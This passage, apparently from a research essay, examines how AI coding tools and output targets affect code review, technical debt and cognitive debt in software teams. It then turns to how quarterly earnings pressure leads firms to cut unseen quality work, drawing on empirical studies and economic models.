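Yet they kept the measures. They wrote that the numbers correlate well with the results that matter, and that engineers could use them with care when considering their careers and their organizations' performance. Tilo reports that managers are to look at teams in the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why they use it so little, and at those in the 90th to check that heavy use is producing matching results. Engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should document this, and managers should treat it as a finding rather than a failure. Amazon also wants over 80% of its developers to use AI weekly, and the memo leaves open whether the measures affect formal performance reviews or promotions.

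An engineer who reads this could reasonably conclude that the numbers still count. The correlation is also weaker support than it sounds, because Goodhart's law describes correlations that break down once people start aiming at the number. The revision probably weakens the reward for visible AI use without removing it, and its effect on code review will depend on what managers reward in practice.

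### Meeting a target honestly

The rise in merged pull requests would mean little if developers at the company with the doubling target had behaved like the Kirorank climbers. He and colleagues looked for signs of such behavior and found very few.

| Suspicion | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Everyone produced more changes as soon as the target was announced | Output rose about 10% around that date in one model and not at all in another; most of each developer's gain came with using AI |
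| Developers split their work into smaller changes | Changes of 10 lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22% of the total, and the number of files per change stayed about the same |
| The extra changes were routine | Per developer, new features rose 2.1-fold and maintenance 1.9-fold, against 1.8-fold for all changes |
| People just worked longer | Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, which explains at most about a fifth of the gain |

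The evidence on splitting is fairly convincing. If developers were dividing up their work, AI's wordier code could still make each change longer, but the number of files per change should have fallen. The sorting by type is less reliable because it depends on titles, and a third of the titles fitted no category. None of the checks measures how useful the added code was.

The timing is also hard to interpret, because the target may have worked mainly by persuading people to take up AI. Its effect would then appear when they took it up, not in June 2025. Even a small rise in output could reflect a large shift away from review, because developers spend less of the week reviewing than writing. In the worked example, a developer who moved 3 hours from reviewing to writing would produce 10% more changes and do 30% less reviewing.

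There is little sign that this happened, though. The median reviewer commented on about as many changes as before. The share of pull requests that eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, so reviewers and authors were not letting everything through. After the target was set, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other changes of similar size.

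The evidence from this company therefore only weakly supports the prediction that developers will spend less time on review to chase a target. It fits better with a milder version in which the amount of close review stayed about the same while the need for it doubled, and the target gave nobody a reason to do more.

The worked example shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Before AI, each developer on the team writes 15 changes a week and has 10 hours for reviewing, so each change gets 40 minutes of review. AI then halves the writing time, so each developer writes 30 changes a week and the team doubles its output, as asked. Nobody has inflated the count or spent less time reviewing, but each change now gets 20 minutes.

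To keep spending the full 40 minutes reviewing each change, the developers would have to use some of the hours that AI saved. Each could then complete 24 changes a week, with 24 hours of writing and 16 of review. That is a 60% increase, but the team would still miss its target of doubling output. It could meet that target only if review took half as long per change or something else did the reviewing, though perhaps nobody noticed this when the target was set.

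Goodhart's law applies here less obviously than at Amazon. The count of merged pull requests remained accurate, but fewer of them had been checked in the same way. In early 2025, a second person had usually approved a pull request before it was merged, and by April 2026 this was noticeably less common. A chart comparing merge counts for the two periods does not show that difference.

### Measuring and rewarding review

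He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside the output target. They also advise firms to decide in advance which changes can merge without human review and to track the code that people no longer read. The company in their study did not test these proposals. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which review coverage and participation were associated with software quality after release, so the measures are at least a reasonable starting point.

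These measures probably would not remain reasonable if they became targets. A reviewer can meet a coverage target by approving changes without comment, and a target for written comments with remarks about variable names, which an AI model can supply in any quantity. Coverage targets are probably most useful as a warning to managers. If output has doubled and coverage has fallen by a fifth, someone should at least have to explain why, though there may be a good reason.

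Giving people credit for reviewing addresses the imbalance in the model more directly. Newman and colleagues suggest making review work visible and citing it in performance evaluations. In their survey, 27% of respondents had seen management encourage or reward review, and 16% of all respondents, or roughly six in ten of those who had seen it, ranked it among the two most helpful measures they had seen. More respondents (31%) had seen extra people or hours assigned to review, but fewer (11%) ranked that among the two most helpful.

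These comparisons are rough, because someone who had seen only two measures could choose both. Newman and colleagues also caution that measures developers report as helpful may not be effective. Nobody appears to have tested whether credit for reviewing leads to fewer faults. How managers awarded the credit would also matter, since counting completed reviews would favor the fastest approver on the team.

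Weakening the reward for output avoids the need to measure review. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. They say this helps explain why fast-food chains typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down, whereas an owner would bear the loss. The pattern is consistent with the model but has other possible explanations, and fast food is very different from software development. Amazon's withdrawal of its leaderboard is a closer example, but no one has reported whether its engineers reviewed code differently afterward.

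The model also supports having some people write code and others review it on a fixed salary. Dedicated reviewers would have no output figures of their own to keep up. But they might lose touch with how the code works, and the writers would no longer learn from reading each other's changes.

Firms could instead reward results. *EngThrive* (2026), which sets out a way to assess developers' productivity, separates activity measures, such as AI use, from outcome measures, such as the time from an idea to its release and the number of pull requests per incident (a failure serious enough to need a response). But even pull requests per incident, like the share of reverts, can hold steady while the number of failures grows, and a team can improve the ratio by splitting every change in two.

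Amazon's senior engineers would prefer to judge people by long-term outcomes, but they concede that these outcomes can arrive late and are hard to separate from everything else going on. A manager who decides on promotions in March will have complete figures for the changes each developer merged that winter, but some of the faults in those changes may not appear until autumn.

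## Why the costs of skipped review arrive late

The time a firm saves by skipping a review shows up in the same week's figures, because the change merges sooner and the reviewer can do other work. Any harm comes later, since a bug may have no effect until a customer uses the software in an unusual way, and confusing code causes no trouble until somebody has to change it. By then the author and the manager may both have moved to other jobs.

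### Technical debt

Programmers often compare this delay to borrowing. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a small team that built investment software by extending a working prototype and rewriting its older parts. Cunningham wrote that releasing the first version of some code is like going into debt. A little debt speeds up the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, the time the team spends on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough debt can bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill.

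Technical debt is the extra future work that results from choosing a quicker but poorer solution. Its principal is the work of fixing the code, and its interest is the extra time other work takes until someone fixes it.

Suppose the online shop wants to sell gift cards before Christmas. A developer copies the existing checkout code instead of adapting it to handle both kinds of sale, which saves 10 hours. Merging the two copies later would take 12 hours. Until someone merges them, developers spend 2 extra hours a week making every checkout change twice.

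| What the shop does next | Net cost of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Stops selling gift cards after 4 weeks | Saves 2 hours (8 − 10) |
| Merges the copies after 3 weeks | 8 hours (6 + 12 − 10) |
| Merges the copies after 26 weeks | 54 hours (52 + 12 − 10) |
| Leaves both copies for a year | 94 hours (104 − 10), with the merging still to do |

Eight hours of extra work later may be well worth it to have gift cards on sale at Christmas. Taking on technical debt makes sense when early delivery is worth more than the extra work it causes, or when the code will not last long. That can change quickly. *Technical Debt*, an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, estimates that poor design starts to slow teams down within weeks rather than months, though this is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement.

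Skipping a review differs from the technical debt Cunningham described. His team knew which code was immature, while a firm that merges unread code does not know whether it has taken on any debt. The change may be good, or it may contain a defect that harms customers as well as slowing down developers.

### Lost understanding and lost reasons

Good code can still be hard to change if nobody understands it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, recalls a student team building a product quickly for an entrepreneurship course. In the eighth week their progress stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain how the parts were supposed to work together or why they had made certain design decisions.

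Storey calls the loss of a team's shared understanding cognitive debt, and the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons intent debt. If an agent wrote the shop's tax exemption for gift cards and nobody studied it, the team has cognitive debt, because no one can predict what another change to the code that calculates tax will do. The shop may exempt gift cards because customers pay the tax when they spend them. If nobody recorded that reason, the team also has intent debt, and a later developer or agent could mistake the exemption for a bug and remove it.

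Human review limits cognitive debt because at least one other person has to understand the change. It can also limit intent debt if the reviewer asks why the change was made and the author records the answer. A team can tidy code years later, but Storey points out that recovering the reasons for a decision can be difficult or impossible.

Teams may not notice that they have lost their understanding of the code. Storey cites Shaw and Nave's finding that people who accept AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. AI-written documentation could make this worse by describing code that no one on the team understands.

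These ideas are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far. Storey offers a framework and an anecdote but no measurements. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires, and notes that it is still unclear what makes the debt accumulate and when it starts to matter.

### When skipping pays the manager but not the firm

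A manager can decide whether to skip a review by comparing the time saved with the expected loss:

expected loss = extra chance of a defect × cost of the defect

Suppose skipping a review saves 1 hour and adds a 2% chance of a defect that will take 100 hours to deal with. The expected loss is 2 hours, so the firm should do the review. But if only 30% of such defects surface while the manager is still in the job, the manager's expected loss is 0.6 hours. Skipping the review leaves the manager 0.4 hours better off and the firm 1 hour worse off.

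The conflict exists only for changes of moderate risk:

| Extra chance of a defect | Firm's expected loss | Manager's expected loss | Who gains by skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 hours | 0.06 hours | Both |
| 2% | 2 hours | 0.6 hours | Only the manager |
| 5% | 5 hours | 1.5 hours | Neither |

The rule does not support reviewing everything, since a correction to a help page probably belongs in the top row. The percentage has to be the *extra* chance of a defect getting through when review is skipped. If reviewers catch half of all defects, skipping review of a change with a 4% chance of containing one adds 2 percentage points.

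The 30% depends on how long managers stay and how long defects stay hidden. If managers leave and defects surface at steady rates, then:

share surfacing in time = manager's average time left ÷ (manager's average time left + defect's average delay)

Some defects lie dormant for years before they cause an outage. If defects take 42 months to surface, a manager with 18 months left bears 18 ÷ (18 + 42), or 30%, of the expected loss. With only 6 months left, the manager's share falls to 12.5%, or 0.25 hours. Stock-market pressure may shorten senior executives' horizons in much the same way.

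Ordinary discounting does not explain the gap. If the firm discounts future losses by 10% a year, a 2-hour loss that arrives in three years counts as 1.5 hours today, which is still more than the hour saved by skipping review. The loss would have to arrive more than seven years later for skipping to make sense for the firm.

A team that skips 100 such reviews a week for a 13-week quarter saves 1,300 hours and creates an expected loss of 2,600 hours, of which the manager will see 780. The quarter looks like a success for the manager, and perhaps for the firm too until the remaining defects appear.

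This can happen even when managers aren't cynical. Many care about what they leave behind, and others cannot see the consequences. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) cites a study of 1,831 people in which only 10% said their business manager actively managed technical debt.

### How much poor code costs

The figures in that example are invented, and research on real code gives only partial guidance on what they should be. In *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt*, Besker, Martini and Bosch (2019) asked 43 developers to report twice a week for seven weeks how much time they had lost to technical debt. Across 473 reports, the average loss was 23.1% of working time. A few developers reported very heavy losses, which raised the average above the median of 17.1%. Extra testing took up more of the lost time than any other activity.

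For ten developers who each work 40 hours, 23% comes to 92 hours a week. That is nearly twice the 50 hours the ten reviewers in the earlier example spent on review. More review would not necessarily have saved those hours, since some of the debt may have been worth taking on or may have come from decisions that no reviewer could have changed.

The reports are also subjective. The researchers recruited companies they already worked with and taught the developers about technical debt beforehand, which may have made them quicker to blame it. But an earlier survey by the same group, which asked for a single overall estimate, produced a figure of 36%, so regular reporting seems to have made people more careful.

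Technical debt can also lead to more debt. On 24% of the occasions, developers said existing debt had forced them to add more, though usually only a little. Most of those interviewed gave time pressure as the reason.

Tornhill and Borg measured code directly. They examined 30,737 files from 39 private codebases, using a score called Code Health that falls when a file contains features known to make code hard to understand. Over 6 to 12 months, developers recorded these results:

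| Code Health | Share of files | Defects per file | Average time to complete a task, compared with healthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 89.0% | 0.25 | Baseline |
| Warning | 9.9% | 0.94 | 78% longer |
| Alert | 1.1% | 3.70 | 124% longer |

Files in the worst group had 15 times as many defects as healthy files. The longest task on a file in that group also took about nine times as long, on average, as the longest task on a healthy file, which would make deadlines much harder to predict.

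These differences are large, but Tornhill and Borg could not show that poor code caused them. A file with many defects may become messy because developers keep patching it. The worst files may also have more defects because they are longer. Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates the score. The middle group may be more useful to a typical firm, because it contains almost nine times as many files as the worst group and its tasks still took much longer than those in the best group.

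Time pressure is one reason firms end up with poorly reviewed code. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers, and most of the high-quality studies among them reported higher productivity and lower quality under pressure. In one survey it cites, 75% of 226 respondents named time pressure as an obstacle to software review.

The results are mixed. One study of industrial projects found no significant increase in defects when schedules were tight. In an experiment on manual testing, people under time pressure found fewer defects but more per hour, and the experimenters calculated that a larger group of hurried testers could find 71% more defects than a smaller group of unhurried ones for the same total effort. Two quick reviews may therefore sometimes find more defects than one slow review.

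Kuutila and colleagues also noticed that most empirical studies report higher productivity under pressure, while most models of software projects assume that a compressed schedule increases the total hours needed. Repairs after release could explain some of this disagreement, because a study that ends at the release date would include the hours saved but not the hours spent on those repairs.

### Speed that fades and complexity that stays

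Studies of AI adoption have begun to follow projects long enough to show some of the later effects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It used the same staggered difference-in-differences method as the study of the company with the doubling target.

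In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. Commits rose by 55% that month and 14.5% in the second, after which the gains in speed disappeared. But warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% on average, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both stayed high.

This looks like technical debt, and He and colleagues found some evidence for that. In their statistical models, increases in complexity and warnings led to slower development later. But debt cannot explain the whole slowdown. They estimate that cancelling the speed gain would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings, far more than the projects experienced. Many developers may have tried Cursor, become frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings,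 some of the speed gain remained.

Most of the extra warnings came from having more code rather than worse code. After adjusting for codebase size, the researchers found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. This is little comfort to firms if reviewers' hours stay the same, because someone has to maintain the additional code even if each line is as good as before.

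The warnings are an imperfect measure of how much the code will slow later work. They came from a tool called SonarQube, and Tornhill and Borg cite an earlier study that found no evidence that violations of SonarQube's rules made tasks take longer. The rise in complexity is therefore the more worrying result.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used the same approach in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* to study agents that submit whole pull requests. They separated projects with no earlier sign of AI use from those that already used an AI code editor.

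| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Code-checker warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

After adopting an agent, projects that already used an AI editor had more complex code but no clear gain in speed. Their complexity had begun to diverge from that of the comparison projects two months before adoption, so the agent probably did not cause all of the increase.

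Both studies cover open-source projects, where volunteers can drop a tool at any time, and their data end in 2025. Neither measured whether people reviewed the code. The loss of quality may also depend on how a team sets up its tools. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links keeping written instructions for AI tools alongside the code to a smaller loss after a project adopts an agent.

### What happens to AI-generated code after it merges

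Tracking individual faults gives a better idea of when the costs arrive. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran code checkers before and after 302,600 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 open-source projects. They found 484,366 new issues, 89% of which were code smells, features that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. They then checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of the project.

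| Age of the issue | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

Older issues are almost as likely to remain as newer ones, which suggests that developers fix most issues early or not for a long time, rather than working through the backlog steadily. For example, an AI-written request to another website had no time limit when it entered one project in December 2024, and it still had none in the latest version that the researchers checked. The program could wait forever if the other site failed to answer, but nobody would notice until that happened.

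The age groups contain different projects and probably different AI models, so they are only a rough guide to how any one issue ages. Developers also leave plenty of issues in their own code, and without a human comparison group, Liu and colleagues could not tell whether AI-generated issues last longer.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared agents with people and found little sign that the agents' code did worse after merging. The study followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted 11.5% of the human changes, compared with 14.5% for Devin and 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Code from all five agents needed no more follow-up work per changed line than human code did.

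But the per-line measure favors verbose code. If two changes do the same job and each needs one later fix, the change with ten times as many lines has a tenth of the follow-up work per line. Claude Code had the lowest follow-up rate of all, but its median change had 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. People may also have given agents easier tasks. Kraishan limits the conclusion to the first 90 days, a period that would miss most of the defects in the manager's example.

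The results are good evidence against an immediate collapse in quality, and so is the fact that the share of reverts did not rise at the company He and colleagues studied. We can learn much less from them about costs that take years to appear.

### The case that debt is getting cheaper

The best direct test of maintainability so far also found no penalty for AI-assisted code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. New developers then each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. Those given AI-assisted code took about as long as the others, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly.

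Random assignment makes this experiment stronger causal evidence than the comparisons of open-source projects. But it took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and covered one modest task instead of years of accumulated changes. It also could not detect cognitive debt, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code. A team that wrote its program by hand would normally understand it better than newcomers do, and the experiment did not measure that advantage.

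AI could also make technical debt matter less by making it easier to remove. Agents can restructure old code, write missing tests, and rebuild a feature from scratch. Storey accepts that AI may reduce technical debt even while it increases the other two kinds of debt. The commits that Liu and colleagues studied removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). However, they added more correctness problems than they fixed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed.

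Managers' incentives would also improve if rewriting code took less time. Suppose a rewrite takes 12 hours and would save 20 hours of later work, of which the manager expects to see 30%, or 6 hours. The firm would gain 8 hours overall, but the manager would lose 6. If AI cuts the rewrite to 2 hours, both gain. This may be the best reason to expect the conflict between managers and firms to shrink.

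Skipping review and rewriting the code later works only for problems that a rewrite can remove. Repairing a security hole does not recover stolen data, and even an easy rewrite cannot recover the reasons for the original code if nobody recorded them. Someone also has to check the rewritten code, or it becomes another unread change.

Poor code still costs money when an agent does the work. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 agent-written pull requests and found that agents reviewing unhealthy code took more steps without making more comments. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) suggests that AI tools perform better in healthy code and may use more tokens in unhealthy code. Even so, a firm might willingly accept a larger token bill to save an engineer an afternoon of work.

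The evidence that AI adoption leaves projects with more complex code is fairly good. The evidence that this complexity will be expensive is weaker, especially if agents do most of the future maintenance. The evidence that skipping human review leads to later technical debt is weaker still. Newman and colleagues suggest that overloading reviewers may lead to such debt, but they relied on interviews and a survey and did not track the code over time.

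### Observations that would decide between the two views

Longer studies could separate the two views, provided they counted the cost of AI use as well as people's hours.

| Observation | If debt is building up | If AI keeps debt cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of similar changes to the same program over two or three years | Rises, especially where people reviewed less | Stays level or falls |
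| AI-introduced issues more than a year old | Remain and accumulate | Become rarer as newer models remove them |
| Developers using agents to change old code that nobody has read | Take longer or cause more failures than with reviewed code | Do about as well as with reviewed code |
| A team's ability to predict what a change will do | Gets worse, and failures increase | May get worse, but failures do not increase |

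Laboratory tests can help measure how code deteriorates over time. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend the same program repeatedly and measures how much they duplicate code or squeeze new logic into existing functions. But such a test cannot show whether a team has forgotten why its program works the way it does.

A firm could test the value of human review more directly by sending a random half of its moderate-risk changes to a human reviewer and recording every later defect, its cost, and the date it surfaced. With 1,000 changes in each group, if skipping review raised the defect rate from 2% to 4%, the unreviewed group would have about 40 faulty changes instead of 20, which is enough to notice. The dates would also show how many defects surfaced within a typical manager's tenure.

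The company with the doubling target averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so a company of that size could collect 2,000 suitable changes fairly quickly. But waiting for the defects would take years, and the manager who approved the trial might have left before the results came in.

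## Whether quarterly earnings pressure makes firms cut unseen quality work

A manager who expects to leave soon may skip reviews because someone else will deal with the consequences. Senior executives at a listed company can have a similar motive even if they plan to stay for years, because the share price matters to them now. US companies report earnings every three months, and investors compare them with forecasts from analysts at banks and brokerages. Executives engage in short-termism when they meet a forecast by giving up later profits that would be worth more even after ordinary discounting.

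*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which stock market pressure leads executives to damage the business to raise current earnings, even though investors are never fooled. Many economists used to doubt that the stock market could cause such short-termism. They reasoned that investors care about future profits and are hard to fool year after year, so an executive who cared about the share price would avoid harming the business to improve one quarter.

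### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

Suppose a company normally earns $100 million a year. Its managers can add $4 million to this year's earnings by skipping maintenance and checks, at a cost of about $5 million next year. Investors see the earnings but not the skipped work. When earnings rise by $1, they expect 50 cents of it to recur every year and attribute the rest to luck. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra 50 cents every year is worth $5, so each extra dollar of earnings adds $5 to the company's market value.

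If investors trusted the managers to do all the work, the managers could skip it and raise the market value by $20 million. Investors know this, so they assume the managers skip it every year. The company then reports $99 million, which is its normal $100 million plus $4 million from this year's skipping, minus $5 million from last year's. Investors add back the missing $1 million and value the business correctly.

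Suppose that one year the managers do all the work. The company reports $95 million, because the work skipped last year is still reducing its earnings. Investors who assume the usual boost from skipping conclude that the business would have earned only $96 million without any skipping, and they cut its value by $20 million, even though the company is in better shape than before. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so.

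How much managers sacrifice depends on how much they care about today's price. Let *s* be the share of their stock that they will sell this year, *a* the proportion of a change in earnings that investors expect to last, and *r* the discount rate. In Stein's model, the largest loss next year that managers will accept for one more dollar now is:

(1 + r) × (1 + s × a ÷ r) ÷ (1 − s)

With a discount rate of 10%, this gives:

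| Share of stock sold | Proportion of a change expected to last | Largest loss accepted for $1 now |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $1.10 |
| 5% | 0.1 | $1.22 |
| 5% | 0.5 | $1.45 |
| 10% | 0.5 | $1.83 |

The right limit for the company is $1.10, which is what a dollar would grow to in a year at 10%. In the third row, managers drop any work that returns less than 45%. The variable *s* can also stand for the chance of a takeover or the need to raise money by issuing new shares, so managers need not be planning to sell. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites survey evidence that firms demand higher returns than their cost of capital would suggest. That fits the model, but ordinary caution about optimistic proposals would produce the same pattern.

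The result depends on investors being unable to see the cut. They can easily see spending on a new factory, but Stein gives the example of a company that temporarily gives its clients more attention in the hope of keeping them longer, which appears in the accounts only as higher operating costs. The theory is hard to test because most of the cuts it predicts can't be found in a company's accounts.

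The second row of the table may describe a start-up, whose future is hard to predict from its current earnings. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups don't worry about current earnings "until they turn positive". Earnings pressure should therefore be stronger at mature software companies than at young ones that are still losing money.

### What executives say they would cut

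In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked financial executives what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. Executives from 401 firms answered. About 80% said their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Only 8% said it might alter its accounting assumptions.

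One interviewee said that auditors can question a firm's accounting but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions. Spending less time on code review would usually count as an ordinary business decision.

The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a company whose cost of capital was 12%, so the project was worth doing. Taking it would lower the quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts were forecasting $1.90.

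| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The chance of accepting the project drops most where the project would turn a met forecast into a missed one. But it does not recover in the last row, where the company will miss badly either way. A manager who cared only about meeting the forecast would have no reason to refuse the project there, so many executives apparently dislike lower earnings in general.

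Technology firms seemed more willing to make these trades. Ninety percent of their executives said the company might cut discretionary spending, compared with 79% at other firms, though the percentages imply that only about 40 technology firms answered. In interviews, finance chiefs mentioned postponing hiring, deferring maintenance, and delaying or canceling software spending. Most said that their bonuses mattered less than their careers, and one said that missing the target would mean losing the job.

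The questions were hypothetical, and only about a tenth of the executives approached answered them. Some of the spending they would cut may be wasteful. But executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to damage their own companies, so the true figures could be higher.

### What companies do near their forecasts

Researchers can check what executives say against company accounts. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compared US companies that narrowly met analysts' profit forecasts with those that narrowly missed them, using about 11,000 annual results from roughly 1,500 firms between 1990 and 2018.

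| Annual growth in | Firms that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Research and development spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
| Selling, general and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Capital spending | 2.0 points lower (not significant) |

Accounting rules help explain the difference between the rows. A company deducts research spending and most salaries from its profits immediately, but it spreads the cost of a building over many years, so canceling the building does little for this year's profit. Code review is like research in this respect, because its cost is almost entirely salaries.

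Terry does not treat the comparison as proof that forecasts cause the cuts. A firm might reduce research because it has run out of good ideas, and the savings might then let it meet its forecast. But far more companies land exactly on the forecast or just above it than just below, which would be unlikely if none were aiming for it. Managers also have a reason to aim for it, since those whose firms just met the forecast received 3.6% more pay and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year. The usual departure rate was 12.3%.

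*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) came closer to testing the *s* in Stein's formula. Chief executives often receive shares that they can't sell until they vest several years later. Because the company sets the vesting date so far ahead, the date is unlikely to depend on which investments look attractive when it arrives. The paper found that research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares and options vested. This is better evidence that concern for the current share price affects decisions. The slower growth in capital spending also suggests that executives don't only make cuts that investors can't see.

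The best evidence that forecasts themselves change behavior suggests that firms respond differently, by adjusting their accounting. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) used mergers between brokerages, which change the set of analysts covering a company for reasons unrelated to the company. Reported earnings moved one for one with the resulting change in forecasts, but through accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. Executives may therefore rely on bookkeeping more than they told Graham and colleagues, whose survey took place soon after the Enron accounting scandal.

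Companies can also raise prices to meet profit forecasts. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism*, found that growth in markups, the gap between price and cost, was 0.8% higher at firms that just met profit forecasts than at firms that just missed. A software company a few cents short of its forecast could raise prices or adjust its accounts without changing how its engineers spend their time.

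The closest parallel to skipped code review comes from workplace safety. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) combined analysts' forecasts with injury records from US workplaces. Rates of injury and illness were roughly 5% to 15% higher at firms that met or just beat forecasts than at firms that missed forecasts or beat them comfortably. The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending.

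Safety work and code review both take up paid time, and when they succeed, nothing goes wrong. Investors cannot see either in the quarter's results. The comparison is limited, though, because some of the extra injuries may have come from people working faster, even at firms that kept all their safety checks. The study is also observational, so a surge in orders could have produced both the injuries and the earnings. Even so, it is the best evidence here that pressure to meet a forecast may lead firms to cut protective work as well as research budgets.

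### Doubts that short-termism is common or costly

Critics have been warning about short-termism for decades. In the 2018 article *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that if American companies had been neglecting their future since the 1980s, their profits should have suffered by then. Instead, profits were close to record highs. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, makes a related case in the 2022 book *Missing the Target*. US research spending has risen overall, and the stock market has given some of its highest valuations to technology companies that investors expected to earn most of their profits far in the future.

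These are good reasons to doubt that the stock market is ruining American business, but they don't rule out the smaller effects that Terry found. Total research spending can grow while firms close to their forecasts trim theirs. Profits also don't reflect all the harm from neglected checks, because some of the harm from faulty software falls on customers or the public.

Short-term targets may even benefit shareholders. Michael Jensen, the economist whose views Stein was disputing, thought pressure from investors could discipline managers who would otherwise spend too freely, and Stein accepts that it can. After leveraged buyouts, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company, firms tend to cut both costs and investment, but no one can tell from the accounts how much of what they cut was worth keeping.

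In Terry's model, managers like large research budgets for prestige, and earnings targets restrain that spending, which raises the average firm's value by about 1%. But companies also learn from one another's research, so the cuts reduce the economy's annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points.

This defense of targets seems weaker for code review, since few executives gain prestige from having their engineers read each other's work. A better defense would be that some review isn't worth its cost. Google's reviewers rarely found bugs even before AI, so a finance chief could reasonably ask what all those hours achieve. Earnings pressure is probably harmful when it leads to cuts that nobody has thought through.

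Estimates of how many companies respond to the pressure also vary. In *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012), 169 finance chiefs of public companies estimated that about 20% of firms manage their earnings. That is far below the 80% in the earlier survey who said they would cut discretionary spending. The questions were different, and many executives may take "managing earnings" to mean misleading accounts, whereas they delay projects openly.

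### Whether less frequent reporting would help

If quarterly reports create the pressure, reporting less often might help companies protect long-term work. The Cato Institute's *Too Much Information* argues that frequent reporting may lead managers to chase quarterly targets at the expense of later profits. The two main studies reach different conclusions about whether less frequent reporting helps.

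*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) examines American companies between 1950 and 1970, when many moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. It found that investment fell substantially at companies that began reporting more often. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) examines Britain, which introduced compulsory quarterly reports in 2007 and abolished them in 2014. It found no clear effect on investment from either change.

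One likely reason is that the British rule was milder. Companies could meet it with a short written update instead of full accounts, which gave investors fewer new numbers to react to. Many companies also kept reporting quarterly after the rule ended in 2014. AJ Bell Investcentre, a British investment platform, cites research showing that barely 10% of listed companies stopped.

The US may soon run its own version of this experiment. On May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed giving companies the option to replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). They would still file an annual report. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the SEC's chairman presented the change as part of an effort to persuade more companies to go public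 and stay public.

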